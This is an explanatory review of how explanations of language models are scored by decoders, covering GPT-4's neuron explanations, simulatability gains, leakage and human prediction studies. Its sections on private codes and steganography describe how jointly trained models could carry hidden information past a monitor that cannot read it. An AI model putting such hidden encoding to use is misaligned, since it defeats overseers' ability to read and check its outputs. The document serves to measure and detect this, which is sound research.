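# Self-decoding as a test of explanations: what it shows when one model both writes and reads them

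## What a decoding test measures and why the decoder matters

A decoding test grades an explanation of an AI model by what a reader can predict or rebuild from it. These tests are popular among researchers who study how language models work internally, largely because there is no set of known correct answers to check explanations against. In self-decoding, one model writes the explanation, and then the same model, or a copy of it, reads the explanation and tries to recover what it describes.

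A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Its makers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts a huge body of existing text well. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public introduction from the company behind the Claude models, explains that a model in use turns words into long lists of numbers and then turns numbers back into words. The lists in the middle are called activations. Each one belongs to a single layer of the model (a stage of the calculation) and a single position in the text. Anyone with access to the model can read every number in an activation and still not know what it stands for.

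Explanations are supposed to help with this. An explanation may cover a model's behaviour, such as why it judged that a patient has heart disease, or an internal state, such as what a given activation holds. It is usually a few sentences of ordinary English, and now a model usually writes it. That model is the explainer, and it may be the model under study or a different one. The decoder is whoever or whatever reads the explanation.

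### Explain, decode, score

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a behavioural decoding test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model was given a short description of a patient, said whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. The researchers then took a second patient from the same medical dataset who differed from the first in at most two recorded features, such as age. A decoder was given both patients' descriptions and the model's answer about the first, and predicted the model's answer about the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then asked the model about the second patient and checked the predictions against its answer.

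When the target is an internal state, the decoder must output numbers. In neuron scoring, GPT-4 describes what activates a single unit of a smaller network, then uses the description to predict how active the unit will be on new text. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one copy of a model turns an activation into text and another copy turns the text back into an activation.

The idea of explanation as communication is older than these systems. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) proposed a score called the communication success rate, which is the fraction of cases in which a reader recovers a classifier's decision from the explainer's message. The reader could be a person or a machine. Treviso and Martins kept the machine reader simple, reasoning that a more powerful one could do well even with bad explanations. Later work has moved toward more powerful readers, and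 the usual decoder is now a large language model.

Decoders are usually models rather than people, mostly because using people takes too much money and time. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions with five decoders, each predicting with and without the explanation. That comes to 1.26 million predictions, too many to hire people to make. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, surveyed work that describes the parts of language models in words. They found that prediction by a second model was the most widespread automated evaluation, and that human evaluation was rarer than in neighbouring fields. They attribute this rarity to the cost of human evaluation, the difficulty of labelling what a component does, and a habit of writing explanations for experts. They also note that when an automated evaluation gives a high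 score, it is hard to know whether the description was good or the decoder was good at spotting patterns.

### Information, truth and usefulness

A high score on a decoding test is direct evidence only that the explanation contains enough information for a particular decoder to do the task. It doesn't directly show that the explanation's statements are true or that a person could use it. The ultimate goal is explanation adequacy, meaning that the text gives its reader a true and useful account of what it is meant to describe.

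Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made that last point precise. Classical information theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, and for such a reader an intercepted encrypted message is full of information about the enemy's plans. Xu and colleagues instead fix a set V of decoders and define the usable information that a text X carries about a target Y as

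I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average error that any decoder in V can reach on Y without the text, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest that any can reach with the text. Error means the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the right answer. If no decoder in V can break the encryption, the message gives them about zero information about Y. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) gives the more everyday example of a French text when every decoder in V reads only English. So a claim that an explanation is informative needs to specify which decoders it is informative for.

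An explanation could identify the right activation while saying something false about it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine an explanation with two halves. The first is that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half alone may be enough for a decoder to rebuild the activation. If so, replacing the second half with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

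This argument is strongest when the decoder has to reconstruct what the explainer saw. False explanations are less likely to pass a test like the one with the two patients, because a wrong account of what drove the diagnosis will tend to give wrong predictions once the patient changes. They can still pass by luck, or by naming something merely correlated with the real cause.

As Feldhus and Kopf note, a description can be accurate and still incomprehensible. The only direct way to check whether it is useful is to give it to people. Most studies use only language models as readers, but Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the same prediction task to both human users and language models.

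### Shared priors

The most ordinary way for a score to be too high is that the decoder could have guessed. A shared prior is background knowledge common to explainer and decoder that lets the decoder get the answer right without help from the text. Suppose a decoder predicts a model's answers correctly 76% of the time after reading its explanations. This sounds respectable until one learns that the same decoder manages 70% with no explanation at all. Mayne and colleagues correct for this with a baseline-adjusted gain, which they call normalized simulatability gain:

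gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

In the example, the gain is (0.76 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.20, so the explanations produced a fifth of the possible improvement. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations added nothing, and a negative value means they made the decoder's predictions worse.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested how much a decoder can guess by having language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that assigns a profession to a biography. On several datasets the decoders scored above 0.7 when they saw only the task description and the class names. The researchers had balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong on half the items. A decoder that always gave the correct label would therefore score 0.5, and to reach 0.7 it had to match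 at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The decoders and the classifiers were different models, so models can evidently share a prior without sharing an origin.

Adding explanations changed little, and their quality hardly seemed to matter. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words like "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another offered "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods averaged 0.712. The explanations may have contained nothing new, or it may have been easier for the decoders to solve the task themselves than to use the explanations. Poché and colleagues favour the second possibility but say that their results do not prove it.

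Subtracting the baseline is clearly right, but it has limits. When the baseline is high, small changes in accuracy have a large effect on the gain. If the decoder is 95% accurate without an explanation, one extra percentage point also yields a gain of 0.20. The gain can also be low even when the explanation is true. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a training method that brings a model's behaviour into line with its stated rules. One version raised the accuracy of a decoder that had *not* seen the rules from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less room for improvement when the decoder was given the rules.

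The subtraction also doesn't account for knowledge that the decoder can use only once it has the explanation. To show this, Poché and colleagues hid the class names behind labels like "Class_0", which should reduce guessing to chance, and then supplied a sham "explanation" that only revealed which label meant "surgeon". With that, the decoder could classify the biographies by itself. The sham beat every real explanation method they tried, even though it contained no information about how the classifier works.

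### Private codes and steganography

A different problem arises when explainer and decoder have come to use words in a way that nobody else does. Say that a text is about tax law, football, cookery or astronomy, each equally likely, and that the explainer's job is to convey which. It writes "bear" for tax law and has an equally odd word for each of the others. A decoder that has learned these habits scores 100%. An outsider who reads "bear" has nothing to go on and scores 25%, the same as guessing. (Had wildlife been one of the four topics, the outsider would have picked it and been wrong every time.)

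The baseline adjustment doesn't expose this problem, which shows up only when the decoder is changed. The explainer's gain is (1.00 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 1, a perfect score, when its partner decodes, and 0 when the outsider does.

As a working definition for NLAs, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) calls wording a private code if the reconstruction depends on it, its stated content is false, and the dependence is specific to the pair that trained together. The last condition can be tested by swapping in a decoder that never trained on the pair's output and measuring how far the score falls. Dingeto says explicitly that none of this implies intent. A private code can arise without it, because if training rewards a pair only for getting the message across, "bear" works as well as any other word. Treviso and Martins had already worried about this when they trained an explainer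 and a reader together. Their explainer picked words from the input text, and they barred it from picking very common ones because it might, for example, have picked "the" for every positive review and "of" for every negative one.

Steganography is information that a text carries beyond its ordinary meaning. In the classical case, a sender and receiver hide a message in innocent-looking text so that a guard who reads it notices nothing. Steganography overlaps with private codes, but the visible text can be true. For example, an explainer might write "this text concerns tax law" when the tone is formal and "this text is about tax law" when it is casual. A human reader correctly learns the topic, but a decoder that picks up on the wording also learns the tone, and the explanation gets credit for both in the score.

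Since the text may look normal, Anwar and colleagues propose testing what readers can do with it. They compare a receiver, who may know the code, with a sentinel, who does not but is otherwise about as capable. The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement from reading the text minus the sentinel's. In the "bear" example, the receiver improves by 75 percentage points and the sentinel by none, so the gap is 75 points. The sentinel has to be capable because otherwise the gap would partly measure the sentinel's weakness.

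### When the advantage is real

A same-model advantage could be legitimate rather than a fault in the measurement. A model might have privileged access, meaning real knowledge of its own workings that other models lack, and its explanations would then deserve to score better.

To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation of its own answer with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. All the decoders came from outside both families, so a code shared by explainer and decoder is unlikely to explain any difference. Self-written explanations still gave a larger baseline-adjusted gain, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across five model families. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with self-written explanations and 31.7% with the replacements.

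So the advantage looks real but small. An outsider who had seen only the question and the answer could provide most of what made the explanations helpful. Some of the remainder may come from reasoning text that a model writes before answering, which the outsider never sees. However, the Gemma 3 models, which produce no such text, also showed an advantage, though it was the smallest of the five.

### Degrees of independence

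Several cases fall between a model reading its own explanation and a human stranger reading it. In the table, "fine-tuning" means training a finished model further on a narrower task.

| Decoder | What it has in common with the explainer | What could inflate the score |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Everything, including its errors | Shared priors; any odd associations already in the weights |
| Separately fine-tuned copy | Starting weights | Shared priors; associations that survive the fine-tuning |
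| Jointly trained copy | Starting weights, and a reward for successful communication | Shared priors; private codes that arise in training |
| Same family | Maker, and usually much of the design and training data | Shared priors; perhaps some common quirks of wording |
| Different family | A good deal of public text and similar training methods | Shared priors |
| Human | Ordinary language and general knowledge | Whatever a sensible person would guess anyway |

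The rows can't be ranked on a single scale. Jointly trained copies end up with different weights, so in one sense they are further apart than a model and itself, yet they are the worst case for private codes. NLAs belong in this row. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start both halves as copies of the model under study and train them together. They acknowledge that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

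The usual remedy is a decoder from a different model family. This should work well against codes that arise in joint training, but it protects less than it seems to against priors the models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. But accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes when they came from different companies, and people pick accurate models as decoders.

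Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found much the same among language models that judge other models' output. The errors of their ten judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. By the standard correction for correlated observations, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), the ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Neither study looked at decoders of explanations. If decoders' errors are about as correlated as judges', a panel of five decoders, the number Mayne and colleagues averaged over, is equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones.

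## GPT-4 as both author and judge of neuron explanations

The best-known use of self-decoding is *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023), which used GPT-4 to explain every neuron it studied in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019. A neuron is a single entry in one of a model's lists of numbers, and its activity is the value of that entry at a given token (a word or a fragment of a word). GPT-4 also made the predictions of activity used to score its explanations. The method caught on quickly, and Feldhus and Kopf list eleven studies, including the original, that scored explanations this way.

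GPT-4 was explaining the neurons of a different model, GPT-2, so it had no privileged access to them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found evidence of such access, but in models trained to explain themselves. If GPT-4 decodes its own explanations of GPT-2 unusually well, it must be because GPT-4 is a good decoder in general, or because it uses the same background knowledge or habits of wording when it writes explanations and when it reads them.

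### From activity to explanation to score

Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 over a large collection of short excerpts and picked those that most activated a given neuron. They showed these to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each paired with the neuron's activity on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 replied with a short explanation, such as "years, specifically four-digit years".

GPT-4 then received the explanation and some other excerpts, without the neuron's activity, and estimated that activity at every token. In this role it is called the simulator. Each estimate is the average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gives each number.

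The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activity a and the simulated activity s, with the tokens of all the scoring excerpts pooled together:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²).

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

For example, suppose a neuron is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". (The OpenAI team did find a "don't stop" neuron, but the numbers here are invented.) GPT-4's explanation is "the word 'stop'", and one scoring excerpt reads "We won't stop at the next stop".

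| | We | won't | stop | at | the | next | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated activity | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The correlation is 0.64. The error on the second "stop" lowers it. Estimating 8 instead of 10 on the first "stop" does not by itself, because correlation ignores scale. If the excerpt had ended in "town" and GPT-4 had estimated 0 there, the score would have been 0.99 with the same faulty explanation.

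The second case is more typical. The scoring set for each neuron has ten excerpts, five on which the neuron is highly active and five chosen at random. The random excerpts are partly meant to penalise overly broad explanations, but five of them will seldom contain a bus stop. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source tools for this kind of work, uses the same neuron to argue that simulation scoring favours broad explanations.

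Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, which the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) call the gold standard. They replaced the neuron's real activity in GPT-2 with the simulated activity and measured how much GPT-2's output probabilities changed, compared with substituting the neuron's average activity. This takes a lot of computing, so they mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

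### Low scores and two comparisons with people

Most of the scores were poor, with an average of about 0.15. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". Scores tended to fall in the later layers of GPT-2, and they fell further when the team tried to explain larger models.

A low score could mean that the explanation is bad, that the simulator is bad, or that the neuron has no short description, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Some evidence supports the last possibility. The team also searched for weighted combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could explain, and in a layer where single neurons scored 0.147 on average, the combinations averaged 0.718. However, the search adjusted each combination to fit GPT-4's simulated activity, so it was more or less built to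 find high scores.

The study made two comparisons with people that bear on self-decoding. In one, people wrote their own explanations. OpenAI found that more capable explainers scored higher, but that even GPT-4's explanations were worse than human ones. Human writers share no private code with GPT-4, so if GPT-4 had such a code with itself, it was not strong enough to put its explanations ahead of theirs.

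The other comparison addressed steganography directly. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the team was concerned that an explanation might predict a neuron's activity in a way that no person could interpret, so it checked whether people preferred the explanations that scored well, and found that they did. This is reassuring about wording that looks like gibberish, but less so about wording that looks sensible and means something slightly different to GPT-4. Preferring an explanation is also easier than using it to make predictions, as experiments on human prediction ask people to do.

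Bills and colleagues had used a stronger model to explain a weaker one, and they also worried that a stronger model might not be trustworthy. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* quotes their hope that "smaller trustworthy models" could eventually do the explaining. If the model writing the explanations is untrustworthy, a second copy of it wouldn't be much of a check on them.

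### Testing the best explanations another way

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations without asking any model to simulate the neuron. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8, so these were the method's successes.

In their observational test, they treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the explanation describes and nothing else. To look for false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each. To look for omissions, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the explanation covered them. They checked the results by hand and found over 95% of the sentences valid.

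Neurons were active on about two thirds of the inputs where their explanations predicted activity (a precision of 0.64), and the explanations covered half of the inputs on which the neurons were active (a recall of 0.50). One neuron that GPT-4 had labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

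These explanations still had an average F1, which combines precision and recall, of 0.56, compared with 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired them with random neurons. Among the 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of only 0.1 with GPT-4's own score. This probably makes the score look worse than it is, because every explanation in the sample scored between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to correlate with. But anyone who picks explanations by their score will be picking from this range.

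Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with a neuron that is active only on "2000". An explanation that also includes "2001" is wrong half the time when tested equally on both. But it can still get a perfect simulation score, because ten excerpts from a large body of text are unlikely to include "2001". This is the bus stop problem again, and a different simulator wouldn't help, because any competent one would make the same correct predictions on those ten excerpts.

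The intervention test checks whether GPT-2 uses neurons the way their explanations suggest. For example, GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers rerun it on that sentence but set selected neurons to the values they had on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to "2001". The full test covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together account for about 27% of all the explanations.

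On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as choosing them at random. Neurons with explanations about numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons chosen by directly measuring which were active on the relevant tokens. Using neurons as the unit of study partly explains these weak results, because the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed GPT-2's behaviour. It can't fully explain them, though, because direct measurement picked more influential neurons from the same network.

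### Detection, sanity checks and random networks

Later work has mostly moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small added network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one thing.

The scoring task has changed too. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced two tasks that need only a yes or no. In detection, the decoder uses an explanation to predict whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, it classifies whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit the explanation. Both tasks take less computation than estimating a number for every token, and they make it easier to count false alarms and omissions separately.

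Scoring an explanation on recall alone or precision alone is a mistake. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a neuron that is active on dogs and cats. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall and "dog" has perfect precision, but the correct explanation is "pet". The three researchers propose two sanity checks for scoring methods, one using missing labels and one using extra labels, and treat passing both as necessary but not sufficient.

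In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had therefore learned nothing. In many settings, the resulting features had explanation scores similar to those of features from trained models. A plausible reason is that even a random network turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so a feature can respond reliably to one word, and "the word 'stop'" can be an accurate explanation of it. The decoder has made no error in such a case, but the high score isn't evidence that the explanation describes something the model learned.

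The test excerpts can also reveal the answer without the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring such features. In 91.3% of the excerpts where a feature was active, its activity peaked on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive excerpts, with 0.5 as chance), compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

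The records don't include the positions of the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. With randomly placed marks on the inactive excerpts, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880, and it no longer clearly beat the models from run to run. There is also little sign that the models used the shortcut, since they mostly ignored the middle token in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. The models may well have reached 0.838 without the shortcut, but nobody could tell from the score alone.

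Even without a shortcut, scores depend heavily on which excerpts are in the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) kept Google's Gemini Flash as the decoder and varied other parts of the procedure. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, where 1 is perfect. When they drew new random sets of excerpts, the reliability of simulation scores was about zero on both models they studied. The ten best-explained features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

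Self-decoding remains common despite all this. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model designed to have more interpretable neurons. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons, then used its own description to predict whether the neuron was active on each of 20 new excerpts. It was right 86.6% of the time for the new design and 56.5% for a small conventional model, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o-mini wrote and used the descriptions for both designs, so a general tendency to understand itself is unlikely to explain a gap that large. That tendency could have raised both scores, however, so the 86.6% is harder to interpret on its own.

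### The same explanations with different simulators

The cleanest way to test whether GPT-4 had an advantage in decoding its own explanations is to keep the explanations and replace the simulator. Chen did this for 400 neurons from the original OpenAI data. The replacements included Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of writing text, and Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta. The table also includes two controls that don't use the right explanation.

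| Simulator | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, which wrote the explanations | 0.160 |
| Jev | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.125 |
| Jev, with explanations shuffled between neurons | 0.017 |
| Rule that predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts | 0.227 |

The shuffled explanations are the best evidence about shared priors. Given the wrong explanation, Jev could predict almost none of the neuron's activity, so it evidently wasn't guessing from general knowledge of language. By contrast, decoders could often guess the outputs of Poché and colleagues' text classifiers without an explanation.

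The rule in the last row uses only the order of the excerpts, not their text. It can beat GPT-4, which didn't see the order, because OpenAI's files list the five excerpts with the highest activity first. A simulator can therefore score well on this test just by telling the active excerpts from the random ones, even if it is poor at picking out the right tokens. Most of Jev's lead over GPT-4 came from separating the excerpts this way, and the lead disappeared when Chen compared the rank order of tokens instead of their values.

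Jev and GPT-4 seem roughly level, which counts against the private code hypothesis. If GPT-4's explanations had depended on a code, an unrelated model should have done clearly worse. But Jev's maker does not disclose its training data, which could include OpenAI's published results. Jev might also simply be a better simulator, in which case its skill could hide a loss from not knowing the code. Llama's lower score doesn't establish that there was a code, because Llama is a much smaller model and the gap between it and GPT-4 could be due to chance.

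To distinguish an explainer's skill from a code it shares with the simulator, one needs explanations by at least two authors, each scored by at least two simulators. Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce come close to this in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), which describes all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their explainer was a version of GPT-4o-mini and their simulator a version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the two had different origins, but training had adapted them to each other. The simulator was trained on descriptions from GPT-4o-mini, and the explainer was then trained on the descriptions the simulator ranked highest. Choi and colleagues warn that a simulator trained this way can learn patterns that people can't interpret, and can then reward descriptions that are less useful to people.

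They compared the explainer's descriptions of 100 neurons with a human expert's, using both the specially trained simulator and a Llama 3.1 70B without that training.

| Author of the descriptions | Trained simulator | Ordinary simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Automated explainer | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.34 |

Switching to the ordinary simulator lowered the scores of the automated descriptions by 0.23 and the human ones by 0.21. Almost all of the drop therefore reflects a weaker simulator, leaving only about 0.02 as a possible private advantage. This estimate may be slightly low, because the expert could see the trained simulator's scores and revise descriptions to raise them, so the human wording may also have adapted to that simulator. With 100 neurons, 0.02 could also easily be noise.

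Van der Ben and colleagues got a similar result when they paraphrased the explanations. The reliability of simulation scores was 0.86 on one model and 0.93 on the other, so the exact wording can't have mattered much. The reliability of fuzzing scores was only about 0.25, but these scores were unreliable under every change they tried, so it's hard to attribute this to the wording in particular.

Most of the known failures of GPT-4's neuron explanations would have happened with any simulator. A test of ten excerpts misses overly broad explanations whichever model reads them, and the lack of causal effects and the high scores on random networks would also have occurred with a different simulator. Changing the simulator does change the scores, sometimes by a lot, but mainly because some simulators are better than others.

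A real same-model effect is most likely to appear where explanations are vague. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It isn't clear whether this includes pasta or flour. GPT-4 might interpret such a phrase the same way when it reads as when it writes, while a person might interpret it differently. None of these studies tested that directly. They also provide little evidence about pairs of models trained together from the start to pass the test, such as the two halves of a natural language autoencoder.

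## Whether explanations help people predict a model

Even when GPT-4 can predict well from an explanation, a person may not be able to. A human simulation study tests this directly by putting people in the decoder's place. But people can do well on such a test without understanding the model. They may know the correct answer to the task and assume that the model does too, or the explanation may state the model's answer.

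### Predicting before and after an explanation

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes a study that controls for both problems. The study used two neural networks, one that classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations came from algorithms, not from a language model. LIME lists the features that most affected a prediction and gives each a weight. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction will very probably stay the same. Prototype shows the known example that the network treats as most similar to the input. Decision Boundary shows edits that would flip the prediction, and Composite combines the other four methods.

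In the forward test, users studied 16 examples with the network's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and repeated the predictions. The explanations never concerned the test inputs, so they couldn't reveal the answers. In the counterfactual test, users saw an input and the network's prediction, and had to predict what the network would do with an edited version. The explanation covered only the original input. Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the network was wrong on half of them, which kept users from succeeding just by giving the true labels.

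Thirty-two undergraduates made 2,166 predictions. Before seeing explanations, they were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income records. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, once they had the explanations. The first two columns group the predictions by type of data, and the last two group the same predictions by type of test.

| Method | Reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
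|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME on income records and Prototype on the counterfactual test. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce about one such result, so the evidence that any of the methods helped is weak. But the margins of error ran from about 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could also have missed modest benefits.

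In one of the failures, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The explanation didn't cover this version because it applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet". Seven of 13 users correctly predicted that the network would switch to negative, about the number expected from guessing.

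### When the explanation gives the answer away

Hase and Bansal could avoid giveaways by testing people on different inputs from the ones explained. This is harder when the explanation is a sentence about one answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the options "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The model's explanation was that if you run too hard, "you are likely to be exhausted", so anyone could pick its answer without reading the question.

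They call this leakage, and they don't consider it a defect. They estimate that explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on commonsense questions like this one, and about 97% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. But leakage lets a decoder score well even if the rest of the explanation has no value.

To separate the two, they had the decoder predict the model's answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone was enough, it counted as leaking. They then worked out the average gain from adding the explanation to the question, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and gave the two groups equal weight:

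LAS = ½ × (gain when leaking + gain when not leaking).

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak, with these invented results:

| Explanations | Number | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 80 | +0.40 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −0.10 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 90 | +0.30 |

The plain gain is high, at 0.30, but the adjusted score is only ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.15, because explanations that didn't name the answer made predictions slightly worse (second row). A drawback of the adjustment is that if 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half the score.

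### A model standing in for people

The decoder and the models that wrote the explanations in that study were all versions of T5, a Google language model. Hase and colleagues trained the explainers and decoders separately from the same starting weights, which makes this close to self-decoding. Three of the researchers also did the decoder's task themselves on 600 items to see whether T5 was a fair substitute for people.

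Human decoders mostly agreed with T5 about which explanations leaked, but much less about which ones helped. The explanation turned a wrong T5 prediction into a right one on 159 items, but did the same for the human decoder on only 50 of them. It turned a right T5 prediction into a wrong one on another 85 items, but misled the human on only 23 of those. Usually the explanation made no difference to the human, who was either right without it or not confused by it. The overall correlation between the human and T5 results was 0.29.

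People predicted human answers more accurately than T5 did, and T5 predicted the answers of T5 models more accurately than people did, with an average difference of about 13 percentage points. Training could account for all of this apparent same-model advantage, because the T5 decoders had trained on the outputs they were predicting, while the humans had no practice.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still makes this substitution. It trains decoders with the same architecture as the explained model and uses their accuracy to approximate how useful the explanations are to people. A correlation of 0.29 is weak support for doing that.

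### Counterfactual questions

With Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, the counterfactual test moved to explanations that language models write about their own answers. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generate related questions of this kind, asked people what each explanation implied about the answers, and then put the questions to the model. They scored explanations in two ways:

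precision = share of the answerable questions on which the reader's prediction matched the model's answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of answerable questions

A question is answerable if the explanation implies an answer to it. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it implies answers to a wider range of questions.

On yes/no questions that require some general knowledge, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained itself afterwards. GPT-3.5's had a precision of about 77% either way. These figures leave out the questions that readers couldn't answer from the explanation, roughly 40% of the total. Nobody predicted the answers without the explanation, so the figures don't show how much the explanations helped. But the explanations clearly affected the predictions,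 because precision fell from 83% to 38% when Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had *not* chosen.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to longer outputs. Explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries, but they had much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

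Chen and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could replace the human readers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Task | Two people | Person and GPT-3.5 | Person and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. People agreed little with each other on the second task, but Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the only reader there, including for GPT-4's own explanations. This self-decoding produced a precision of over 90%.

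Using GPT-4 as the reader doesn't seem to have favoured its own explanations by much. They beat GPT-3.5's by 6.5 points when GPT-4 read them, and by 5.5 points when people read them to answer the yes/no questions. The tasks differ, so the extra point could easily have nothing to do with who was reading.

### Why plausible explanations don't predict better

Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, meaning whether they were factually correct and made logical sense. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.01. Disagreement among raters can't account for this, because their ratings correlated with each other at 0.39.

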